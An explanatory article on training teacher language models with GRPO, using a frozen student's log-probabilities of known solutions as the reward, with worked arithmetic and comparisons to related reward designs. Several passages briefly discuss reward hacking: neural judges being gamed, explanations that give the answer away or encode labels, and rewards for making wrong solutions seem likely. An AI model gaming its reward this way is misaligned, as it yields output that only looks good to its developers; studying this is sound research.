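# Training teacher models by reinforcement learning to write explanations, with a student model's log-probabilities as the reward

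## What teachers, students and log-probabilities are

Developers usually train language models to solve problems, but they can also train a model to explain them. This model, the teacher, writes explanations, hints, practice problems or tutoring turns for a second model, the student, and its reward depends on how the student responds. Developers train the teacher by reinforcement learning, in which a model produces an output, receives a numerical score for it and changes so that high-scoring outputs become more probable. The best-known version comes from *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (Cetin, Zhao and Tang, 2025), a paper from the Japanese company Sakana AI. The teacher in that paper receives both a question and its solution, and its reward is based largely on the probability that a student model assigns to the solution after reading the teacher's explanation.

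### Probabilities and their logarithms

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. *N-gram Language Models* (Minneker, 2026), a set of university lecture slides, gives an example in which the next word after "The students opened their" has a probability of 0.35 of being "books", 0.22 of being "laptops" and 0.0001 of being "refrigerator". A model writes by drawing one token at a time from such probabilities. It can also use them to score text from any other source, because it assigns a probability to whatever token comes next, even one it would almost never produce.

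The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditioned on the tokens before it. A thousand tokens with a probability of 0.35 each have a joint probability of about 10⁻⁴⁵⁶, which is too small for ordinary computer arithmetic to represent. Logarithms avoid this problem by turning the multiplication into a sum, as Wiegmann, Wolska and colleagues (2024) note in their lecture notes on language modelling. The natural log-probability of the same thousand tokens is about −1,050.

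The log-probability of a token is 0 when the model is certain of it and grows more negative as the token becomes more surprising. Suppose a known solution has three tokens, and a student that sees only the question assigns them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1. The log-probabilities are −0.69, −0.22 and −2.30, an average of −1.07. If an explanation placed before the solution raises the last probability to 0.6, the average rises to −0.48, even though the student has generated nothing and might still get the problem wrong if it tried. The change in log-probability depends on the ratio between the new and old probabilities, so a rise from 0.001 to 0.01 increases the average as much as a rise from 0.1 to 1.

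A related quantity, the KL divergence, compares two whole distributions instead of looking up the probability of one token. For distributions P and Q over the possible next tokens it is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · log( P(x) / Q(x) ),

where the sum runs over all tokens x. It measures how much more surprising text drawn from P is, on average, to a model that expects Q, and it is zero only when the two are identical. Say a teacher with the solution in its prompt puts 0.9 on "4" and 0.1 on "5" as the next token, while a student without the solution puts 0.5 on each. The divergence from teacher to student is 0.37. With the roles swapped it is 0.51, so the direction has to be stated whenever the measure is used.

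### Rewards for correct answers, and GRPO

Most reinforcement learning for reasoning uses a much coarser reward. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a model rewarded for correct final answers, which fixed rules or program tests could check, and for putting its reasoning and answers in the required format. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. DeepSeek avoided using neural networks to judge reasoning because it had found them susceptible to reward hacking, in which outputs earn high scores without being good. A student's log-probabilities also come from a neural network, so the same concern applies to teachers trained on them.

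The algorithm behind that result, and behind Sakana AI's teacher, is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. An older algorithm, PPO, needs a second network, often as large as the model itself, to estimate what score to expect. GRPO does without it. For each prompt the model samples a group of outputs, and each output competes with the others in its group. The advantage of output i is

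Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation,

where rᵢ is the output's reward and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group. Every token in the output receives this same advantage. Training then makes the tokens of above-average outputs more probable and those of below-average outputs less probable, while a KL penalty holds the model near a reference copy. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 outputs per question and *DeepSeek-R1* used 16. Four are enough to show the arithmetic.

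| Rewards of the four outputs | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 (one correct answer) | 0.25 | 0.43 | 1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 (no correct answer) | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| −1, −2, −3, −6 (graded scores) | −3 | 1.87 | 1.07, 0.53, 0, −1.60 |

Training stalls when a group contains no correct answer. All the rewards are equal, so the formula would divide zero by zero, and by convention the advantages are set to zero. *ExTra* (2026) proves that the reward then contributes no gradient. Only the KL penalty still acts on the model, which *VeriGate* (2026) warns can cause drift or even unlearning on hard prompts. Even a model that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts will fail all sixteen attempts in a group about 85% of the time. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) calls the set of such problems the "dead zone" and found it large. On a hard set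 of problems, ordinary GRPO solved only about 35% when allowed sixteen tries at each. According to *Learning on the Job* (2025), the signal is strongest when roughly half of the attempts succeed.

A sparse reward comes only with a correct final answer. A dense reward often means feedback at every step of an output, but for a teacher that writes explanations it means a single graded score for each explanation. This score can rank explanations even when none of them leads the student to the answer. The last row of the table shows a dense reward in this second sense.

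Dense rewards alone do not guarantee learning, though. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) gave a small model a path-finding puzzle on a graph with ten branches, each ten nodes long, which it never solved at the start. Two of the methods they tried computed a reward for each step from the success of trial continuations, so where no continuation succeeded, the step rewards were zero too. For one of these methods, they then had stronger models, which solved 65% and 85% of the puzzles, produce the continuations. This made about half or more of the step rewards non-zero, but the trained model still solved nothing and often lapsed into repeating characters. Prakash and Buvanesh suspect that the stronger models were too different from the one being trained. Mixing in easier puzzles with five branches of five nodes worked, but mixing in puzzles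 with only two branches, or with branches of two nodes, did not help.

A student's log-probability avoids the first of these failures, because some explanations will nearly always make a given solution more probable than others do. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which removes the scale of the rewards, so scores of −1.00, −1.01, −1.02 and −1.05 yield the same advantages as the −1, −2, −3 and −6 in the table. A trivial difference between explanations can therefore change the teacher as much as a large one. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), when rewards are correct-or-incorrect, the same division gives larger advantages on questions that the model almost always gets right or almost always gets wrong.

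### Distillation, and why strong solvers can teach badly

Developers can also improve a model that cannot yet find correct answers through distillation, in which a student learns by supervised training to reproduce text that a teacher wrote. *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (2026) traces the technique to work by Hinton and colleagues in 2015 and its use on whole generated sequences to Kim and Rush in 2016. The main approach now is to train small models on the long reasoning of strong ones such as DeepSeek-R1. The training text always contains the correct solution, so the student learns something from every example. Many reasoning models therefore end up as sources of training text for other models. Cetin and colleagues see a mismatch in this, because the teacher was rewarded for solving problems and not for whether others could learn from what it wrote.

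The strongest model is not always the best teacher, and the ranking of teachers depends on the student. In *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026) had 11 teachers write solutions to 5,000 mathematics problems and trained five students on each teacher's set. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 91.1% on four mathematics benchmarks, and Qwen-3-8B averaged 82.5%. Yet the smallest student, with 3 billion parameters, reached 29.6% after training on DeepSeek-R1's solutions and 34.2% after training on Qwen-3-8B's. For the largest student, with 14 billion parameters, DeepSeek-R1 was within half a point of the best teacher.

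One comparison in *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) comes close to isolating the cause, because its two teachers solved problems about equally well (average accuracies of 58.98% and 58.92%), but one had also been rewarded for brevity. The student's accuracy fell from 58.96% to 56.88% under that teacher, probably because the shortened reasoning left out steps the student needed. *From Solver Trajectories to Teaching Trajectories* (2026) points to the opposite problem in ordinary solvers, which leave failed attempts in the text that mislead the reasoning after them.

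A larger reversal appears in on-policy distillation, where the student writes its own attempt and the teacher assigns a log-probability to each token. Ma (2026), in *Proximity over Strength in On-Policy Distillation*, started with a student that averaged 7.10 points out of 100 on 172 programming problems. One teacher was a copy of that student, improved to 14.65 by reinforcement learning, and it raised the student's score to 13.55. Two much stronger teachers, which scored 34.99 and 30.42 on the same problems, each lowered the student's score to below 4. The successful teacher also assigned the highest log-probabilities to the student's reasoning. But it began as a copy of the student, and Ma has not yet tested whether an unrelated teacher with equally high log-probabilities would do as well.

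*Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) found that the benefits of a stronger teacher, such as more usable training data, can still outweigh any mismatch with a small student. It advises developers to check first that distillation helps at all, and then to prefer the better-performing teacher if the candidates differ substantially. This is a sensible default for choosing among existing models, but a model's ability to solve problems is only an indirect measure of how well it teaches.

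How familiar a text is to a student does not directly measure how well it teaches either, since a student has little to learn from text it could already have written. When Yang and colleagues compared teachers for a student with 7 billion parameters, the student learned best from a teacher whose text it found moderately surprising, and worst from the one whose text it found most surprising.

### Explanations judged by their students

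The idea of measuring an explanation by its effect on a learner came from a different problem, explaining the decisions of neural networks. Many methods highlight the words that supposedly led to a classifier's prediction, but they disagree about which words those are. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020) proposed training a student model to predict the classifier's outputs, once with the highlights as extra training material and once without. They measured the value of the explanations by how much the highlights improved the student's accuracy on new texts without highlights.

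The measure is hard to cheat because the student doesn't see the explanation at test time. An explanation that is still present can encode the answer, for instance by marking the opening words of every positive film review and the words just after them in every negative one. Pruthi and colleagues tested this trick, which would earn a perfect score in some tests that leave the explanation in view. In their test, a student with 1,000 training reviews matched the classifier 82.8% of the time after learning from the trick, 91.5% with no explanations and 93.9% with the best highlighting method. The measure was harder to apply to people. Thirty crowdworkers studied highlighted reviews and then predicted the classifier's labels for new ones. Those who had seen random highlights got 75% right, against 69% and 68% for those who had seen highlights from two real methods. With so few participants, the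 differences were not statistically significant.

*Learning to Scaffold* (Fernandes, Treviso and colleagues, 2022) turned the test into a training objective. Its procedure alternates between training the student on the current highlights and adjusting the program that produces them, so that the student would have been better at predicting the classifier without highlights. With 1,000 film reviews to learn from, students agreed with the classifier 92.56% of the time, compared with 85.72% with the best fixed method and 83.44% without explanations. On images, the gains were at most about two points. Adjusting the program requires computing how a small change in the highlights would alter the student's learning, which is possible because highlights are continuous numbers. Prose consists of discrete words, but reinforcement learning can still improve a writer of prose because it needs only a score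 for each finished text.

*Can Language Models Teach Weaker Agents?* (Saha, Hase and Bansal, 2023) introduced teaching through prose explanations. Saha and colleagues prompted larger language models to explain questions to smaller ones, without training either. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts, a small student answered 58% correctly with its own explanations and up to 63% with a larger model's. To choose which questions to explain, they defined an explanation's usefulness as the rise it causes in the student's probability of the correct answer. When they measured that rise directly and gave the student explanations for only the 20% of questions where it was largest, the student reached 76%. Explaining every question gave only 63% because it also passed on the teacher's errors.

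They also tested whether the benefit lasted on new questions that nobody explained to the student. After reading worked examples with a larger model's explanations, the student went from 55% to 61.6% on these questions. A good part of that gain came from the examples themselves, which brought it to 59% without any explanations. A teacher could also push the student down to chance by deliberately choosing the questions where its explanations would do most harm.

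These studies leave two candidates for the reward. The first is the student's probability of the right answer while it can see the explanation. This takes little compute and gives a graded score from the start of training, but an explanation can raise it by giving the answer away. The second is the student's performance after the explanation is removed. This is much closer to what people mean by teaching, but measuring it requires a round of learning and testing. Reinforcement learning will strengthen whatever earns a higher reward, so the choice between these two, or of something in between, determines what kind of teacher the training produces.

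## How a teacher that already knows the solution is trained

Cetin and colleagues chose the one of these rewards that takes less compute, the student's probability of the right answer with the explanation still in its context. Their goal is to produce new student models, and they use the teacher to write the training text. In the first phase, reinforcement learning trains the teacher, while a student with fixed weights scores its explanations. In the second, the trained teacher explains every problem in a dataset, and new students are trained on those explanations by supervised learning.

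### Moving an explanation from the teacher to the student

An ordinary reasoning model receives a question and writes its reasoning, followed by a solution. The teacher's prompt instead includes the solution, directly after the question. In one of the paper's examples, the problem is to find the range of x⁴ + 4x² + 4 when x is zero or more. The answer is [4, ∞), because the expression equals (x² + 2)², which is 4 at x = 0 and grows without limit as x increases.

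| Model | Text it receives | Text it writes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary solver | The question | Reasoning, then "the range is [4, ∞)" |
| Teacher | The question, then "the range is [4, ∞)" | An explanation |
| Scoring student | The question, the explanation, then "the range is [4, ∞)" | Nothing |
| New student, once trained | A new question | Reasoning, then a solution |

The teacher's response starts with the solution already filled in, as though the teacher had just written it. The instructions are to write a solution and then a detailed account of the thinking that led to it. They don't mention a student, so the teacher can learn to adapt to one only from the reward.

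The teacher's explanation reads as if the answer were still unknown, unlike a textbook explanation. The example begins "Okay, so I need to find the range of the function". The teacher writes this way because its text will later stand in for the student's own reasoning. The training code extracts the explanation, replaces the markers around it with the ones the student uses for reasoning, and places it between the question and the solution.

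### One step of training

In each step, the teacher writes 64 explanations for each of 16 problems. Cetin and colleagues state only a batch size of 1,024 and a group size of 64, but another of their runs confirms that the batch size counts explanations. That run used the same batch and group sizes and went through 1,389 problems once in 86 steps, or about 16 problems per step.

The student then processes each assembled text in a single pass, without generating anything. This pass provides both parts of the reward, because a language model's probability for a token depends only on the tokens before it. The log-probabilities of the solution tokens depend on the question and the whole explanation, so they show how strongly the explanation points to that solution. The probabilities of the explanation tokens, which depend only on the question and the preceding steps, are used to penalize steps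 that would seem implausible to a reader without the solution. The training code also applies a penalty of −1 when an explanation lacks the required markers or exceeds the length limit.

GRPO then compares the 64 explanations of each problem only with one another, so explanations gain no advantage from belonging to an easy problem, where the student would assign the solution a high probability after almost any explanation. Every 32 steps, the training code updates the reference copy in GRPO's KL penalty towards the current teacher, so the penalty restrains sudden changes more than gradual ones.

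Each training step changes the teacher's weights slightly but leaves the student's unchanged. If the teacher wrote the same explanation at the first step and the last, the student would therefore assign the same probability to the solution both times.

### The recipe and its cost

The teacher starts as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters from the Chinese company Alibaba. Before reinforcement learning, it gets a short round of supervised training on existing reasoning texts, rearranged so that the solution comes first, to familiarise it with this unusual format. The original texts were generated by DeepSeek-R1 and come from a dataset published by the company Bespoke Labs. The student used for scoring is also from Bespoke Labs and is a version of the same Qwen model, already trained to use the student's format.

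| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Teacher | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, after the warm-up |
| Scoring student | Bespoke-Stratos-7B, frozen |
| Problems available | Just under 17,000 |
| Training steps | 125 |
| Explanations per step | 1,024, in groups of 64 |
| Learning rate | 0.000001, constant |
| Length limit | 16,384 tokens |
| Penalty for bad format or excess length | −1 |
| Hardware | One machine with eight Nvidia H100 GPUs |

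Cetin and colleagues describe the problems as mathematics and coding, but Bespoke Labs' description of *Bespoke-Stratos-17k* (2025) lists about 10,000 mathematics problems, 5,000 coding problems and 1,000 science problems and puzzles. At 16 problems per step, 125 steps cover only 2,000 problems, about one in eight. The teacher later explains the whole set, so most of its final explanations are for problems on which it was never rewarded. A smaller batch of 256, with more steps, gave only slightly worse results.

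Writing the explanations takes over 90% of the training time. A model writes one token at a time but can read an existing text in parallel, so scoring with the student adds little time. The code that Cetin and colleagues released uses eight GPUs, four to generate text and four to train. According to the repository, the reinforcement learning phase can take multiple days, though four GPUs in total should also be enough.

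The published comparison makes it easy to overlook the days spent training the teacher. Sakana AI reported when it announced the method that training a student with 32 billion parameters took less than a day on one machine, where traditional reinforcement learning would have taken months. That figure can hardly include the teacher's training, and two days on eight GPUs already amount to 384 GPU-hours. Buying explanations from a large model, the rival approach, was also inexpensive. Bespoke Labs generated its dataset with DeepSeek-R1 in an hour and a half for $800. A trained teacher may therefore save nothing on a single set of 17,000 problems, and the financial case depends on reusing the same small teacher for many more.

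### Why the solution helps, and what it costs to have one

A solver learns nothing from problems on which all its attempts fail, and for a model with 7 billion parameters these include many competition problems. The teacher avoids this exploration problem because it does not have to search for an answer. The training code supplies the solution that follows each explanation, good or bad.

The method needs both the solution in the prompt, which makes the task manageable for a small model, and the graded score, which lets the teacher learn from poor early attempts. If the reward instead depended on whether the student answered correctly, then even with the solution, the teacher would learn nothing from a problem that the student failed after all 64 explanations.

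Supplying the solution also makes it simpler to collect training text later. Developers who collect reasoning from a solver have to discard attempts with wrong answers, and the checker can make mistakes. *Bespoke-Stratos*, Bespoke Labs' post announcing the dataset, reports that an earlier rule-based checker rejected many correct mathematics solutions. Using GPT-4o-mini instead raised the share of correct solutions kept from 25% to 73%. The teacher's texts don't need this filter because they all end with the supplied solution.

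A high reward does not guarantee that the reasoning before the solution is valid. The training loop also does not check the solution itself, so if the dataset contains a wrong one, the teacher gets a higher reward for an explanation that makes the wrong answer seem likely to the student.

The method's drawback is that every problem needs a known solution. Ordinary reinforcement learning also needs an answer key or a set of program tests to check answers against. But a solver needs these only during training and can afterwards attempt problems that nobody has solved, whereas the teacher needs a solution for each new problem it explains, even after training. Cetin and colleagues acknowledge that where solutions are missing, small teachers may again have to rely on larger models, though less than earlier methods did.

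A solution can also contain much more than a final answer. One coding problem in the paper is to compute how many sheets of paper are needed to print N pages on both sides. Its solution gives the key idea (divide by two and round up), a program, and a paragraph on why the program works. A teacher with this text in its prompt already has most of the argument. The teacher still has to turn it into a line of reasoning that a reader could follow from the question alone.

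*Sherpa* (2026), a method for training tutors, has the teacher solve the problem privately instead of supplying a solution in the prompt. The teacher then keeps its draft in view during the conversation with the student. This allows it to tutor on problems without a written solution, but brings back part of the original difficulty, because a teacher that cannot solve the problem will work from a faulty draft.

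### Training the new students

After reinforcement learning, the teacher writes one explanation for each problem, now with a limit of about 32,000 tokens. The new students start from the ordinary versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct with 7 or 32 billion parameters. The frozen student that scored the explanations is not trained in this phase either.

The student learns by plain imitation to produce each example's explanation and solution from its question. Cetin and colleagues trained students for three passes over the full set of 16,710 examples, or five passes over a random sample of 1,000. They did not edit the explanations, and they used the same questions, solutions and training settings as the earlier projects they compared against. Any difference between the students should therefore come from the explanations.

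Cetin and colleagues trained the smaller students on the first explanation the teacher wrote for each problem. They made one exception for the larger students, which were sensitive to explanations cut off at the 16,384-token training limit. For these students, the teacher wrote up to 16 explanations per problem, and the researchers kept one that fit within the limit. If none did, they chose one using the scoring student's log-probabilities for the solution.

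### How independent the scoring student is

The student has its own weights, and training the teacher does not change them. The teacher can therefore raise its reward only by writing different text, not by changing the student so that bad explanations score well.

The teacher and the student are both built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The student, which does the scoring, is Bespoke Labs' *Bespoke-Stratos-7B*, a version of Qwen further trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. The teacher is the same Qwen model after a warm-up on reasoning from the same dataset. DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, also produced the solutions that the teacher sees. This qualifies the claim that a small teacher can replace a large one. The method doesn't need the large model to write the final explanations, but the published version still depends on it for the solutions and for the reasoning used to train both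 models.

The paper does not discuss a further overlap. Bespoke Labs trained the scoring student with three passes over the dataset from which the teacher's problems come, so the student had already trained on the solutions whose probability it computes. General familiarity with a solution would matter little, since it raises the scores of all 64 explanations and GRPO uses only the differences between them. But the student had learned each solution as the continuation of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. It may therefore assign the solution the highest probability after an explanation that resembles that reasoning, whether or not another reader would find that explanation clearer.

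Cetin and colleagues checked whether the choice of student matters by replacing the student with another Qwen model, which they had trained on only 1,000 examples. The new rewards were close to the original ones, which makes it less likely that the scores depend on memorised solutions. The test does not show how a student from a different model family would score the same explanations.

It is harder to determine how much of the teacher's ability comes from the warm-up. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) found that students learn mainly from the structure of long reasoning, such as its reflection and backtracking. Training on examples with wrong answers did little harm. If structure matters most, even a short warm-up on DeepSeek-R1's texts could give the teacher much of their benefit before reinforcement learning begins. In their repository,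 Cetin and colleagues recommend the same warm-up data even to developers who use their own problems, which gives some support to this view.

For the printing problem, the paper includes the full text of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and the trained teacher's explanation. The two are almost identical, down to the same hesitation over a division. Cetin and colleagues present the pair to illustrate the extra checks that their teacher adds, so one of the figures may contain the wrong text. If both are correct, the teacher had probably memorised this example during the warm-up.

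### Comprehension while reading

During the teacher's training, the student receives an explanation followed by the solution, and the reward measures how probable the student found the solution. Sakana AI describes this reward as depending on how well the explanations help the student recover correct solutions, but the student never tries to produce a solution during this training. The reward therefore measures how well the student understands one problem when it has the explanation. The new students are tested on whether they can produce the reasoning themselves, on problems given without explanations.

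A student that does well with a teacher's help may not do well without it. *PIVOT* (2026) discusses POPE, a method that gives a student the opening of a teacher's solution and lets it write the rest. Learning to continue from a good opening does not necessarily teach the student to write one, and POPE made little progress in the experiment. Training rewards improved when the student also learned directly from the text of the openings. The new students of Cetin and colleagues learn directly from the explanations, which avoids this failure. But *PIVOT* also points out that a stronger model's successful solution can be a poor thing to imitate if it differs too much from what the student would write. The penalty for implausible steps addresses that risk indirectly, by comparing the teacher's text with the frozen student's predictions.

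Rewarding the teacher for the student's measured improvement would have taken far more computation. The 125 steps produced 128,000 explanations, and each would have required training a copy of the student and testing it on other problems. Even then, the effect of a single explanation on a model with 7 billion parameters would probably be too small to distinguish from chance.

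## Scoring an explanation by the student's log-probabilities

The teacher's reward combines a solution score, computed from the frozen student's log-probabilities for the solution tokens, with a penalty for implausible steps in the explanation.

### The solution score

Cetin and colleagues write the solution score as r^SS. For a solution of n tokens it is

r^SS = (1/n) · Σ log pₜ + α · min log pₜ,

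where pₜ is the probability that the student assigns to the t-th solution token, given the question, the explanation and the solution tokens before it. The first part is the average log-probability. The second is the lowest log-probability of any solution token, times α = 0.01. The score reaches its maximum of 0 only if the student is certain of every token.

Suppose a solution has four tokens, and the last is the numerical answer. The student assigns these tokens the following probabilities given each of two explanations, A and B.

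| Explanation | Probabilities of the solution tokens | Average log-probability | Lowest log-probability | Solution score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 0.5 | −0.282 | −0.693 | −0.289 |
| B | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.05 | −0.828 | −2.996 | −0.858 |

B makes the second token slightly more probable than A does, but it leaves the answer itself improbable, so A scores much higher.

A reward for correct answers would often miss this difference. If the student wrote one solution after each explanation, it would reproduce the known solution with probability 0.324 after A and 0.036 after B. If only that exact text counted as correct, both attempts would fail about 65% of the time, and both explanations would then earn a reward of zero.

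The reward is dense in the sense that the solution score can rank two explanations even when a student that always chose its most probable token would fail after both. Suppose the student gives a wrong number a probability of 0.45 and the right number 0.4 after explanation A, but 0.9 and 0.05 after explanation B. A would score −0.35 and B −0.86, because the right number is more probable after A.

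### What the average and the minimum do

If the log-probabilities were summed instead of averaged, the size of the solution score would depend on the length of the solution. The score would then far outweigh the plausibility penalty, which is also part of the teacher's reward, on problems with long solutions but not on those with short ones. If the solution score were the whole reward, this would not matter, because all explanations in a group share one solution and GRPO removes the scale of their rewards. Yu, Ji and colleagues make this point about length normalisation in *RLPR* (2025).

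An average gives each token little weight in a long solution. If the probability of the answer falls from 0.5 to 0.05, the average log-probability falls by 0.58 in a solution of four tokens but by only 0.008 in one of 300. The minimum compensates by giving the least probable token an extra weight of 0.01 at any length. If the answer is the least probable token both before and after the fall, the minimum lowers the score by another 0.023, which quadruples the effect in the long solution. In the four-token example, the minimum makes up only 2 to 4% of the score.

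Cetin and colleagues chose α to make the parts of the reward roughly equal in size on the teacher's first explanations. The lowest log-probability must therefore have been around a hundred times the average. If the average were −0.1, for example, the lowest would be −10, a probability of about 0.00005. They report that small changes to the weights hardly affected the ranking of explanations, and they did not search extensively for better values.

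A token this improbable may have nothing to do with the answer. It could be a word the student would not have chosen, such as an unusual opening to a paragraph. If that word is equally improbable after every explanation, GRPO cancels its effect, so the minimum contributes nothing. If its probability varies for reasons unrelated to the quality of the explanation, the minimum adds noise.

*Direct Reasoning Optimization* (2025) also addresses the problem that averaging dilutes the few tokens that depend on the reasoning. Its more targeted solution, developed for models that score their own reasoning, is to give more weight to the tokens whose probability varies most across different attempts at the same question. The weighted score followed the reasoning-dependent tokens much more closely than an average did, especially when they made up less than a tenth of the reference answer. The same weighting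 could be used for a teacher, since the student already scores every solution token after each of the 64 explanations.

There is little direct evidence that the minimum helps. Cetin and colleagues trained one teacher with α set to zero, and its students averaged 47.43% on three benchmarks, compared with 49.50% for the full reward. But α also multiplies a similar term in the plausibility penalty, so this run removed both terms, and they did not train a teacher that lacked only the minimum. The explanations also became much longer, which they attribute to the missing part of the penalty.

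### One number for the whole explanation

The solution score does not show which sentence of an explanation helped. GRPO gives every token in an explanation the same advantage, so a digression in a good explanation becomes more probable along with the decisive step, and a sound step in a bad explanation becomes less probable. Some of these errors cancel out over many explanations, because the same digression also appears in bad ones. To find the helpful sentence directly, the training code would have to insert the solution after each sentence and rescore it with the student.

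*GeneralThinker* (Piao and Park, 2026) tested a way to divide credit among tokens that takes less compute. It trained a model on its own reasoning, and the reward was the log-probability the model gave the correct answer after that reasoning. Like the teacher's reward, this assigns the same credit to every token. The paper then added a correction from a second pass with the answer in the prompt. The correction compares each reasoning token's probability in this pass with its probability under a reference copy of the model that did not have the answer. A token gains credit if its probability increased more than those of the other tokens in the same reasoning.

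For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the correction raised average accuracy from 31.49% to 33.97% on mathematics and science benchmarks, and from 36.37% to 37.04% on general ones. Without limits on the corrections, accuracy on the general benchmarks fell to 34.31%. Piao and Park tried four strengths of correction, and only the one they adopted beat the plain reward on the general benchmarks. More than half of the gain in mathematics and science came from a single competition set, where solving four more problems raised accuracy by ten points. Finer credit may help a teacher too, but this experiment is only weak evidence for this.

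### One pass instead of many sampled answers

The obvious alternative to reading off probabilities is to let the student write several answers and count the correct ones. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, showed how the two are related. In their method, VeriFree, a model writes its reasoning and an answer, and the training code replaces that answer with the reference answer. The reward is the probability that the model assigns to the whole reference answer, which is the product of its token probabilities. If y* is the only text that counts as correct, the expected reward for a sampled answer y is

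Σ P(y) · [1 if y = y*, otherwise 0] = P(y*).

Sampling therefore only estimates a probability that one pass gives exactly. For explanation A, where the true value is 0.324, an estimate from sixteen sampled answers would have a standard error of about 0.12. After explanation B, the student would need 27 attempts on average to succeed once. Zhou and colleagues prove that using the exact probability never makes the training signal noisier than using a sampled answer.

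The pass also takes much less compute than sampling answers. Sampling sixteen answers to each of the 1,024 explanations in a training step would mean generating over 16,000 more texts.

VeriFree worked well on short answers. Zhou and colleagues trained models on about 61,000 questions whose answers had fewer than seven tokens. Their largest model, with 8 billion parameters, scored 67.2% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 65.9% when a separate model checked its answers during training. For the smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, the two methods scored the same.

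One advantage of sampling is that a checker can accept a correct answer in any form. With log-probabilities, a student that is confident in "1.6" gets a low score if the reference answer is "8/5", even though the two are equal. Zhou and colleagues added equivalent answers to one training set and saw only a slight improvement, so this may matter little when answers are short. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of automatic checking in reinforcement learning, nevertheless concludes that probability rewards give too little credit to correct paraphrases. The teacher's reference solutions can run to several paragraphs and include a program, which leaves far more room for alternative wording. Some methods for training tutors use sampled answers even though they require more computation.

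### Probability or log-probability

Methods differ in how they combine the token probabilities into a reward. VeriFree multiplies them, RLPR (Yu and colleagues) averages them, and the solution score mainly averages their logarithms. Two more invented explanations, C and D, illustrate the differences.

| Explanation | Token probabilities | Product | Mean probability | Mean log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
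| A | 0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 0.5 | 0.324 | 0.775 | −0.28 |
| B | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.05 | 0.036 | 0.688 | −0.83 |
| C | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.0005 | 0.0004 | 0.675 | −1.98 |
| D | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.130 | 0.600 | −0.51 |

For any one problem, the product and the mean log-probability rank explanations in the same order but space them differently. The answer is a hundred times more probable after B than after C. That raises the mean log-probability by 1.15, about twice the difference between B and A, but raises the product by only 0.036, an eighth of the difference between B and A. The mean log-probability therefore gives substantial reward for progress while success is still unlikely, whereas the product gives most of its reward near success.

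Scoring by mean probability can change the ranking. It puts D last, although the student is more than three times as likely to reproduce the whole solution after D as after B.

Yu and colleagues preferred the mean of the token probabilities to their product because a single improbable token can dominate the product. In their example, the token probabilities are 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9 in one case and 0.05, 0.7 and 0.9 in the other. The product is five times larger in the second case, while the mean rises only from 0.54 to 0.55. The first token might have a low probability only because it is an unexpected synonym.

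RLPR also subtracts the score that the reference answer gets without any reasoning, and sets negative results to zero. Subtracting the same amount from every reward in a group has no effect under GRPO, so any benefit with GRPO probably comes from the cut-off at zero, which gives all reasoning that is worse than none the same reward. RLPR skips questions on which the rewards barely vary, so that GRPO does not magnify trivial differences. The published settings for Sakana AI's teacher include no such filter.

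Yu and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters on about 77,000 questions outside mathematics, without restricting the length of the answers. It averaged 53.6% on seven benchmarks, compared with 52.6% for training with rule-based checking and 49.4% for VeriFree. When they replaced the mean probability with the likelihood of the whole answer as the reward, accuracy fell from 55.4% to 33.5% on TheoremQA and from 56.5% to 34.2% on Minerva, two tests of quantitative reasoning. Both scores were lower than the untrained model's, which were 41.4% and 37.6%.

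Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, found instead that only the log-probability performed well in all their settings. They trained two 3-billion-parameter models, one from Meta's Llama family and one from the Qwen family. Two of their datasets contained mathematics problems with short answers, and the other two contained long texts (proofs and responses to general instructions).

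The table shows their results for the Qwen model on MATH (a set of competition problems) and on the proofs. Perplexity is the exponential of the negative mean log-probability of the reference answer, so lower is better and 1 means certainty.

| Training reward | MATH accuracy, most probable answer | MATH accuracy, sampled answer | MATH perplexity | Proof perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 21.2% | 16.6% | 8.92 | 3.27 |
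| Correct or incorrect | 55.9% | 55.4% | 8.25 | not tested |
| Product (VeriFree) | 56.5% | 53.3% | 5.85 | 3.27 |
| Mean probability (as in RLPR) | 57.4% | 47.3% | 1.97 | 2.78 |
| Summed log-probability | 56.8% | 44.2% | 1.55 | 2.77 |
| Mean log-probability | 56.1% | 42.5% | 1.64 | 2.78 |

On short answers, the choice of reward hardly affects accuracy when the model gives its most probable answer. When the model samples its answers, training with log-probability rewards makes it about ten points less accurate than training with the other rewards. Kwiatkowski and colleagues attribute this to the logarithm's heavy penalty for confident mistakes. The model learns to leave some probability on every plausible answer, so sampling sometimes picks a wrong one.

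With the product as the reward, the model learned nothing on the proofs. The probability of reproducing a long text exactly is so close to zero that the rewards were too small to learn from. On the general instructions, training with this reward worsened the Llama model's perplexity from 3.85 to 4.84.

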